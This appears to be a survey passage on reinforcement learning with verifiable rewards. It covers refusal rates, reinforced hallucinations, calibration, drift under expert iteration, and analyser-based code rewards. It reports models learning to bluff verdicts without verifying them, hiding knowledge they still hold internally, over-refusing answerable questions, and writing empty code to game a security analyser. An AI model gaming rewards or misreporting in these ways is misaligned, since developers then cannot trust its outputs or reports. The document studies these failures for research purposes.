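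| Model | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | Answers answerable questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 10.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 8.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| The same model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

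DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive reasoning training, refused unanswerable questions somewhat less often than DeepSeek-V3 on one benchmark and much less often on another (9.1% versus 31.2%). We would expect this if training on answers discourages refusal, but the two models also differ in other ways.

The small Qwen model originally refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were misleading as a warning. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its refusal rate on unanswerable questions to 59.2%. Much of the failure was therefore default behavior that a prompt could change, as with code structure and security.

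About 30% of the questions in Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning stage were unanswerable, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. On these, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It lost 1 point for refusing an answerable question. Without that penalty, the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions. Even with it, Abstain-R1 was about ten percentage points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions.

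Strong models also guess too much. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. At least 33 of more than 36 frontier models scored below zero, so they gave more wrong answers than right ones. These scores were measured at one point in time and don't show whether RLVR caused the guessing.

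### Rewarding false statements along the way

Training can also make a model more confident in specific false claims. GRPO reinforces all of a correct response, including any false statements in its reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember such statements.

They trained six open models to answer questions about general knowledge and about a collection of stories and articles. They extracted false statements from rewarded responses and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They then tested later checkpoints on these questions and compared how often the models chose the false statement before and after the update that rewarded it.

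The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements that the models had made about questions outside training, it rose by only 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in the same response made almost no difference. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 reduced the effect by only about half a point on the one dataset where it was tried.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions, possibly because GRPO gives correct responses a larger advantage when they are rarer. If one response in eight is correct, every statement in it gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for statements in correct responses when seven are correct.

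To measure abstention, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After a false statement earned a reward, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. The rate fell in all six models on both datasets, by 4.39 to 17.64 points. It did not fall consistently for statements from outside training.

This is good evidence of drift because the test tracks particular statements through training and has a control group. But choosing "None of the above" means rejecting the listed answers, which differs from admitting ignorance. The test also doesn't measure how often the models would repeat the false statements unprompted.

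### When does a bluff pay?

Some claims are easier to check than others. For example, a failing test can prove that a program is buggy, but passing tests can't prove that it is correct. Suppose a model reviews programs and receives a reward b whenever it says "correct", even if the program is buggy. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward r only if a checker confirms the failure.

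If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. In a GRPO group of n responses of which k are bluffs, the average reward is (k·b + (n − k)·pr)/n. Subtracting this from each type's expected reward gives

- bluff: ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)
- attempt: (k/n) · (pr − b)

Training therefore favors honest attempts when pr/b is greater than 1. For example, if b is 0.3, p is 0.7 and r is 0.4, an honest attempt earns 0.28 on average, so training favors bluffing. Raising r to 0.5 increases that average to 0.35, which is enough to favor honesty. These formulas apply when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, since dividing by it can move the threshold.

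Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. They made buggy copies of reference solutions to MBPP problems by changing one detail. In one copy, the function that computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression multiplies by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it gives 7 as the fifth term instead of 9.

They also used logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. Here b was the reward for saying that the goal follows but not giving a valid proof. In a third test, which used school mathematics problems, the model got the sure reward for answering "I don't know".

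The threshold predicted the outcomes well, with p measured before reinforcement learning. Bottman and Oblomkov define a collapse as ending with at most 20% honest verdicts. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, while runs with pr/b well below 1 usually did.

| pr/b | Coder: buggy programs called buggy | Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
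|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

These figures come from the end of training, after 100 steps in all but one run. At a ratio of 1.25, both models avoided collapse and the rate at which they caught bugs was recovering, but it was still lower than before training.

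The models that collapsed on the easier logic puzzles still had the relevant knowledge but no longer reported it. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. In the collapsed models, this classifier still ranked the puzzles almost correctly, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

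### Spillover and the early dip

The simple threshold accounts only for buggy programs. On correct programs, answering "correct" earns b and answering "buggy" earns nothing. Training on these programs makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on them and, to some extent, on buggy programs too.

As explained earlier, a prompt pushes hardest when the model is undecided about it, in proportion to h(1 − h), where h is here the probability of answering "buggy". Let W_t be the sum of this quantity over buggy programs and W_o its sum over correct ones. Let s be the strength of the spillover from correct to buggy programs, compared with the effect of buggy programs on each other. The net push toward honesty on buggy programs is then proportional to

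W_t · (pr − b) − s · W_o · b

where p is now an average that gives more weight to undecided cases. Honesty rises when

pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · W_o / W_t

If the two sums are equal and the spillover is complete (s = 1), κ is 1 and the threshold doubles to 2. In the earlier example with r at 0.5, buggy programs push toward honesty by 0.05, but correct programs push away from it by 0.3. Honesty would not rise until the attempt earned 0.6 on average. Bottman and Oblomkov measured gradients in the code models and found a starting threshold of about 2.1.

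As the model learns to recognize correct programs, it becomes less undecided about them, so W_o and κ fall. The threshold returns toward 1, which explains why some runs get worse before they improve. With a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 26% after ten steps and to zero by step 30, but had risen to 32% at step 80.

This dip disappeared when the coder was trained only on buggy programs. By step 10 the coder called 92% of them buggy, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

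### The race

Training should also raise the success rate p, because a checker rewards only valid attempts. If the ratio starts slightly below 1, bluffs become more common at first, but attempts can improve enough to raise the ratio above 1 before the model stops making them. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race.

To test the idea, they compared the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the original success rate, whether or not the attempt was valid. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. On the easier logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The success rate in the checker runs had risen from 77% to about 86%, which brought the ratio to about 1.06.

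A model can win this race only within a narrow range of ratios, which a simple simulation put at about 0.92 to 0.95 for the easier puzzles. Before the runs on harder puzzles at 0.92 finished, the researchers recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering. None of the three recovered, although they ended more honest than the lottery runs.

### Paying too much for honesty

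Raising r helps only up to a point, because rewards for finding bugs also spill over to correct programs and push the model toward calling them "buggy". In the simplified case with equal sums and complete spillover, this push outweighs the push from the correct programs themselves once pr/b exceeds 2. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated from the measured gradients that the limit for the code models is about 2.15 to 2.2.

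The results in the table fit this estimate. At a ratio of 2, both models recognized correct programs about as well as before training. At 3, the coder called only 45% of them correct and Phi only 52%. The limit for code is just above the ratio needed to avoid an early dip. Even the runs at 2 beat the starting models by only about three points, averaged across the two kinds of program.

Lowering the reward r for verified attempts partway through training can avoid some of these problems. A high reward at first improves the success rate and settles the model's verdicts on the other class. Once the success rate is high enough for the ratio to exceed 1 at the intended, lower reward, the developer cuts r to that level.

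On the harder puzzles, the generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then switched to a reward at which the ratio was 1.07 for the improved model but would have been 0.92 for the original one. In three runs that started from the improved model, the honesty rate stayed at or above 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. In three runs that used this reward from the start, it ended at 20% to 47%. The researchers didn't try the schedule on code.

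All the models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and each code setting was run only once. The rewards were also artificial. Hidden tests could have identified the buggy programs, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the answer "correct" without running those tests, to imitate bugs that tests miss. The experiments therefore show what happens under a reward with this flaw, but not how common such rewards are.

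### Rewards for abstaining

The same calculation applies when the guaranteed reward is for saying "I don't know". If the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, adding λ to each changes them to 1 + λ, λ and 0. For a model with an average success rate of p, the expected reward for answering is at least as high as for abstaining when λ is no more than p/(1 − p).

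The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Bottman and Oblomkov used answered 70.1% of the school problems correctly, which gives a threshold of 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter of this threshold, the model abstained on only 1% to 3% of test problems. When the penalty was four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

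In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. They trained two models on four-option medical exam questions with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstains | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstains |
|---|---|---|
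| −0.5 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With an abstention reward of a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. At a = −0.5 this threshold is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing right at random among four options, so it is unsurprising that neither model abstained.

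Average accuracy can also explain why Granite collapsed and Qwen didn't. Before training, without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% right and 53.2% wrong, for an average reward of −0.06. Always abstaining was better whenever the reward for abstaining was zero or more. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average reward of +0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 it could get by always abstaining.

The version of Qwen with a reward of 0.3 gave 17.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the original model did when it could abstain, but it also gave 17.4 points fewer correct ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

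An abstention reward can also have no effect. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a slightly different reward, this version abstained on 39% of problems, answered 26% incorrectly and answered only 35% correctly. It therefore avoided 8 points of errors but lost 31 points of correct answers. Random replacement may partly explain this, because it doesn't teach a model which questions to refuse.

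### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Under Chow's rule, a model should still answer the questions it knows well, even when the penalty for wrong answers is high. Che and colleagues explain why training can make the model stop answering those questions too.

If a model answers with probability a, the reward's push on the log-odds of answering is a(1 − a) times the average gain from answering. The KL penalty's opposing push contains the same factor, which is 0.25 at a = 50% but only about 0.001 at a = 0.1%. Both pushes therefore nearly vanish once the model has almost stopped answering, and the penalty meant to keep it close to the reference model is too weak to bring it back.

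A model learns to abstain too often when answering everything loses points on average and it uses the same parameters for different questions. Training on the questions it gets wrong makes it more likely to abstain, even on questions it could answer. The average reward rises from a negative number toward zero as this happens, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well.

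Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of factual questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. With its first token, the model had to choose whether to answer or refuse. They tracked 500 separate questions of the kind it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

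In a control experiment without the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong, the median probability of answering stayed at nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that those questions caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It began answering again after more than 6,000 steps, but this was a single run.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, can add the opposite error. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer that loses 4.5 points. After the division, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same advantage if the penalty were 1 point, and a single correct answer would get +2.65. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect when answers are this rare. A penalty of 4.5 should discourage answers that are less than 82% likely to be right, but training now encourages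 any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right.

TruthRL and TIAR, two other studies that Che and colleagues discuss, reduced false answers without runaway refusal, so collapse isn't inevitable. Both used a penalty of 1, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering didn't lose points on average. Results could also differ when models refuse in ordinary prose, without a forced choice at the first token.

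### Scoring confidence instead

An alternative is to have the model always answer and report how confident it is. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A pass/fail reward doesn't encourage calibration, because a correct answer earns 1 at any stated confidence.

The Brier score rewards a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the reported confidence, the score is 1 − (Y − c)². A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%. Whatever the model's accuracy, its average score is highest when it reports that accuracy as its confidence.

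Used alone as a reward, the Brier score can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, but one that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports 0% scores a perfect 1. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), add the Brier score to a reward for correctness. Che and colleagues calculate that correctness should have the greater weight, because with equal weights the incentive to become more accurate vanishes as accuracy approaches zero. If correctness counts double, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and the deliberate error still scores 1.

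They trained their models this way and applied a confidence threshold only afterwards, to decide which answers to show. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error in confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an error of 0.05. Because the threshold is not used in training, a developer can change it without retraining the model.

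These experiments measured confidence with a simple readout of the model's internal activity, so they don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence accurately in words. Che and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence follows how committed a model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

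## What happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own passing outputs?

Expert iteration repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own passing outputs. In each round, the verifier checks every output and removes those with errors it can detect. It doesn't check style, readability or variety, so the next model learns these from whatever outputs pass.

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K's school word problems. When Zhang kept only solutions with correct answers, accuracy on new problems rose from 80.5% to 85.8%. Without a check, it fell to 73.2%.

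### Neutral drift

Suppose a model solves a programming problem with either a loop or recursion, and both kinds of program pass equally often. The selection formula then predicts no change in the share of recursive programs, but the share can still change by chance because each round trains on a limited number of samples.

Geneticists study the same process in traits that neither help nor harm survival. In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of fixed size from the previous one. *Population genetics* (2024) explains that one variant eventually takes over the population. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that the Wright–Fisher model exactly describes a language model that only counts single words, when each new version learns from a finite sample of the previous version's text.

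Let x be the share of recursion among passing programs. Each round keeps N independent passing samples, and the next model uses recursion exactly as often as those samples do. The new share, x′, then has a mean of x and a variance of x(1 − x)/N. A simple measure of variety is x(1 − x), which is largest when the two styles are equally common and zero when one has disappeared. Its expected value after one round is

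E[x′(1 − x′)] = x − x² − x(1 − x)/N = x(1 − x)(1 − 1/N)

The expected share therefore stays constant, while variety shrinks on average to 1 − 1/N of its previous value each round. With N = 100, about 61% of the original variety (0.99^50) remains after 50 rounds.

Even when recursion's expected share stays constant, its actual share can drift in any one run. If it starts at 50%, its share after 50 rounds has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, so one run may end with mostly loops and another with mostly recursion. Readability could drift in the same way, so if it falls in a single run, we can't tell whether training selected against it or it fell by chance. Several runs would help, because neutral drift should raise readability in some and lower it in others.

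Rare styles are the most likely to disappear. A style with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and in this model a style that is absent once can never return.

The right value of N depends on how many problems share a habit. In the first round of Xinyu Zhang's experiment, 46,836 solutions to 7,473 problems had correct answers, or about six per problem. If the model learns a separate style for each problem, N is about six and variety shrinks quickly. If it learns one general habit for all the problems, N is closer to 46,836, and five rounds of neutral drift would remove only about 0.01% of the variety.

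### What the simple model leaves out

Real training breaks the model's assumptions in several ways, some of which protect variety. If each round uses 90 passing samples and 10 human-written programs that always contain recursion at its original share, the average loss of variety never exceeds about 5%, because the human programs keep returning the share toward its original level. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly adds verified real data in every generation.

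A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model also counteracts drift. Restarting each round from the original model can help too, but only if fine-tuning is light enough to preserve some of that model's behavior, which an exact refit would erase.

Using more samples each round slows the loss. If the number of samples, N, starts at 100 and doubles every round, the total loss stays below 2%. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that replacing the data each round with a finite set of the model's own samples reduces expected diversity, but that accumulating or retaining data can prevent the damage.

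Other departures, such as samples that are not independent, make the loss faster. *Break Step* (2026) studied models that trained on their own text without a verifier. Seven checkpoints quickly lost diversity in their wording when the software reused the same random numbers in every generation, but all seven kept it when each request had its own random seed. Some of the collapse seen in repeated training may therefore come from a software setting that is easy to change.

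Sampling temperature can also narrow a model's outputs. At a temperature of 1, a model samples from its own probabilities, and lower settings favor its most likely tokens. Suppose a single token decides between recursion and a loop, and the model initially gives recursion a 60% probability. Sampling at 0.7 raises the odds to the power 1/0.7, which gives recursion a 64% share of the samples. If each new model matches the share in the samples it trains on, recursion reaches 92% after five rounds, even with unlimited samples. The more common style gains every round, so this isn't neutral drift. The three experiments with repeated rounds described below all sampled at 0.7 or 0.75.

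Few properties have no effect at all on how often the next model passes. Fine-tuning on shortened proofs, for instance, improved miniF2F results by about 2%, so even proof length can matter.

### Does the algorithm favor one correct answer over another?

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyzed how different training algorithms treat several correct solutions to the same problem. GRPO gives them all the same reward, so without noise their relative frequencies stay the same. But each update uses a finite batch, which adds random changes with variance x(1 − x)/B, where B is the batch size. This variance has the same form as the one in the recursion example. Without a strong enough force favoring diversity, the model eventually settles on one or a few correct solutions.

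They predict a faster loss under STaR, an early form of expert iteration that trains a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right. If a and b are the shares of two solutions among all correct ones, the logarithm of a/b grows at a rate of a − b. If one solution had a 60% share and another had 40%, the ratio between them would grow, and it would grow faster as the gap widened.

The recursion example has no such effect because an exact refit to passing samples leaves the ratio unchanged on average, so expert iteration doesn't have to be winner-takes-all. The outcome depends largely on how the developer chooses samples and how the update spreads between them. The original STaR used only the model's most likely solution to each problem, which would plausibly favor the leading solution.

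### Self-improvement reversal

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found in *Progress or Regress?* that accuracy and variety could move in opposite directions. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics and code. They first fine-tuned each model on the solutions supplied with the dataset. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem, and a program checked them against the known answers.

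The study compared three methods. The first fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, as in expert iteration. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a correct answer over an incorrect one. The third alternated between the first two.

Wu, Li and Liu found that accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds of training. With expert iteration, LLaMA-2-7B improved from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K. But in Mistral-7B, which they examined more closely, the diversity of both correct and incorrect answers fell under all three training methods, whether measured by the number of distinct word sequences, differences in meaning, or the number of distinct equations. They call this combination of higher accuracy and declining broader abilities "self-improvement reversal".

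The researchers also gave the first model up to 64 attempts at problems that it had missed and later models had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mostly made the model better at choosing answers it could already produce. This evidence is weak for CommonsenseQA, the general-knowledge test, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost always include the right one. It is more convincing for mathematics and code.

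Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems. Accuracy fell with expert iteration and with the alternating method, but rose with DPO. They argue that DPO's gains came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, because the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But that gap can widen even when accuracy improves at both levels. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the relative gap would grow from 80% to about 82%.

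### Restarting from the original model

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reported more favorable results from testing ReST-EM, a form of expert iteration, on Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the researchers sampled from the latest model but fine-tuned the original one. They drew 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each coding problem, and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data.

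On the MATH benchmark, the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so repeating the process did more than add data. The trained model also had a higher Pass@K for every number of attempts tested, whereas a model that had narrowed to fewer correct answers would be expected to do worse when given many attempts. The researchers also found no major decline on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

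The coding results were worse. Most of the improvement on APPS, the coding benchmark used for training, came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH.

They also compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest one. The two performed similarly on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, which was not used in training. This is direct evidence that restarting from the original model can help preserve abilities outside the training tasks.

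These results are compatible with the fall in diversity that Wu and colleagues found. Pass@K rises if more problems have at least one correct attempt, even if the correct attempts look more alike. Singh and colleagues didn't measure the variety of correct solutions directly, and they ran only a few rounds.

### Five rounds with different checks

Xinyu Zhang's experiment repeatedly fine-tuned the latest model and tracked its accuracy and the diversity of its solutions. One version kept solutions that agreed with the most common answer among eight attempts. Another required a correct answer and also checked the arithmetic, the consistency of intermediate values, and simple constraints, such as requiring a whole number of people. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlaps, so a higher score means less variety.

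| Which solutions training kept | GSM8K accuracy after round 5 | MATH-500 accuracy after round 5 | Self-BLEU, round 1 → round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 73.2% | 41.4% | 0.32 → 0.64 |
| Most common answer | 85.1% | 48.0% | 0.31 → 0.40 |
| Correct answer | 85.8% | 46.2% | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Correct answer and sound steps | 91.0% | 51.2% | 0.30 → 0.35 |

The original model scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a harder test outside the training data. Generalization therefore did not decline overall under any of the three filters, but variety fell under all of them. With the answer check alone, MATH-500 accuracy peaked at 47.2% in round 2 and then fell by a point, which is within the variation Xinyu Zhang saw between evaluation runs.

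The unfiltered version exaggerates the effect of having no check, because it also used far less data. It kept one solution per problem, while the version with the answer check kept about six. In the neutral model, refitting exactly to a single sample would remove all variety in one round.

The step check preserved more variety than the answer check, even though it kept only about four solutions per problem, which should have made neutral drift faster. Sample size therefore doesn't explain the difference. Xinyu Zhang's explanation is that the step check stopped the model from collapsing onto fragile shortcuts.

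Arithmetic in the written solutions allows a cleaner comparison between training that checks a property and training that doesn't. In the first round, about 16% of solutions with correct answers failed the arithmetic check. By round 5, this share was 15.3% when training checked only answers, 9.1% when it also checked steps, and 21.2% when the solutions were unfiltered. With answer checking alone, the share barely changed, which is evidence that unchecked properties don't always decay.

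The step check is also incomplete. Its arithmetic part passes any solution in which the program can't find an arithmetic expression, although the other parts can still reject that solution. Xinyu Zhang says the methods' stability over many rounds still needs to be confirmed.

A model can train on its most common answers without an answer key, but the standard for a passing answer then changes with the model. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) found that repeatedly selecting the most common answer can narrow the model's candidate answers until it has trouble recovering correct alternatives. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces it and makes the right one rarer. The paper's method, which also rewards novelty, preserved more of these alternatives.

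### When the model writes the tests

If the model also writes the tests, their coverage can change from round to round. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its time-conversion program passes its own tests. A program that ignores hours would pass tests such as "0:30" and "0:45". The pass rate could then rise because the tests had become easier, even if the programs stayed the same or got worse. To tell whether the programs had improved, a developer would have to run the same separate tests after every round.

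Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* by scoring programs on fixed tests. Their method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes 16 of each, and the software runs every program on the new tests and on the dataset's own tests. A program's reward is the number of dataset tests it passes, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests.

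The dataset tests also determine the rewards for the new tests. CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all the dataset tests. If every correct program passes a new test, the test earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. If any correct program fails it, the test loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct and 10 are wrong. A test that accepts all the correct programs and rejects seven wrong ones scores 7. A test that accepts everything scores 0. A test with a mistaken expected answer, which rejects a correct program and accepts four wrong ones, scores −4.

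Wang and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models for 350 steps with a KL penalty. On average, the share of correct new tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3.

A separate comparison used a simpler reward that gave a test 1 point whenever all the correct programs passed it, with nothing extra for catching wrong ones. Wrong programs then passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

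CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all the dataset tests, even if the program is wrong. A new test that exposes the program's bug then cannot earn a positive reward. The method is therefore poorly suited to teaching a model to find bugs that the dataset tests consistently miss.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the test writer, which receives a problem and a buggy program and must supply an input and the expected output. *ATGEN* gets harder examples by repeatedly sampling programs from GPT-4o-mini, which isn't trained further, and choosing one that passes the current test but is still wrong.

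This contest stays tied to the task because a reference solution determines whether the test's expected output is right, and human-written tests confirm that the chosen program is wrong. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter test writer produced a correct test that exposed the bug in 14.4% of cases. Reinforcement learning raised this to 34.0% without the changing opponent and to 37.0% with it, so most of the improvement came without the opponent.

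Harder opponents also made the tests less accurate. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on sampling attempts from 10 to 30, the share of inputs that could expose a bug rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but the share of tests with the right expected output fell from 74.1% to 70.7%, possibly because the right output is harder to work out for unusual inputs. Without the reference solution, some of those wrong outputs would look like successful attacks, because a correct program also fails a test whose expected output is wrong.

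Wang and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model using only tests written by a smaller CURE model. It improved about as much as a model trained on the dataset's tests. The test writer had already learned from dataset tests and didn't change during this run, so the result doesn't show that a model can safely rely on its own tests indefinitely. The researchers suggest extending CURE to training without any labelled data. The programs and tests could then come to share mistakes, with no outside check to expose them.

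## Does scoring more properties solve the problem?

Besides scoring the property that drifts, a developer can change the training problems, limit how far training moves the model, or correct its outputs afterwards. These remedies address different causes of drift and have different drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a term to the reward | Rewards the property directly, so its direction no longer depends only on selection and chance | A measure that can score every output, and a weight to tune |
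| Pay a reward only if a second check also passes | Stops training from reinforcing passing outputs that lack the property | Fewer rewarded outputs, so less training signal |
| Add training problems that need the property | Counters habits that spill over from problems where the property doesn't matter | New problems with reliable labels, and a risk that the new habit spreads too far |
| Hold the model near its starting point | Limits all changes, including random ones | Slower progress on the task, and no help with properties that were poor from the start |
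| Filter or repair outputs afterwards | Narrows the coverage gap but doesn't act on drift | Extra computation for every output, and repairs that can break working code |

A KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, does little about selection. In the earlier example where readable programs passed less often, readability fell by 11 points as the pass rate rose by 55, or 0.2 points for each point gained. In the ideal case, a stronger penalty doesn't change that ratio, so it protects readability only by reducing the gain in pass rate. The penalty is more useful against random drift, which doesn't raise the pass rate.

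Adding a second check directly changes which programs are rewarded. In the same example, 40% of programs passed before training and 60% of those were readable, so a reward that also required readability would go to 24% of programs. If training raised the share passing both checks to 95%, about 98% of all programs would be readable, compared with 61% without the second check. The second check also weakens the training signal. At the start of training, the chance that no program in a group of eight earns a reward rises from about 2% to 11%.

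The readability check doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly accepted one unreadable program in ten, only about 6% of the rewarded programs would be unreadable, and in the ideal case that share would stay the same during training. But a real model may learn to write the kinds of unreadable programs that the check misses, which would increase that share.

### Rewards from code analysers

Static analysers can check every program for known flaws, so code is an easy place to try scoring more properties. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen coding models with three different rewards: the share of unit tests passed, a score of 1 if their analyser found no flaw and 0 otherwise, and a weighted average of the two.

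One set of tasks involved database queries, where the danger is SQL injection. If a program pastes a user's text straight into a query, an attacker can type in commands. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 85 new tasks.

| Reward | Passes the tests | Analyser finds no flaw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
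| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone almost eliminated programs without a detected flaw. Their share also ended below 10% in two smaller models, so this is some of the strongest evidence of unfavorable drift in code. The analyser tends to flag too much, so some flagged programs may be safe, but it flagged few of this model's programs before training. Selection can't easily explain why that share fell by 82 points when the pass rate rose by only 22. The habit of pasting text into queries probably spread from task to task.

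The effect was much smaller for other flaws. On a broader set of security tasks, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs without a detected flaw fell from 39% to 35%. On tasks where the analyser checked for maintenance problems such as missing type annotations, it fell from 16% to 15%.

Combining the two rewards seems to have solved the problem for database queries. But the analyser that supplied the reward was also used to evaluate the result, so the 100% doesn't rule out flaws that the analyser misses.

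Yao and colleagues combined the rewards because, in early experiments with an analyser-only reward, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which have no flaws to find. In their later comparison, the extent of this problem varied by model. On the maintenance tasks, the smallest model's test pass rate fell from 20% to 4% under the analyser-only reward, while 99.8% of its programs passed the analyser. The 7-billion-parameter model's test pass rate fell only from 59% to 56%.

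Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) encountered the same problem in *PurpCode* while training models to write secure code and refuse to help with cyberattacks. Their models learned that writing no code is always "secure". The researchers therefore gave the full point on secure-coding tasks only to responses that contained code. A refusal earned 0.8, because the model should still refuse malicious requests.

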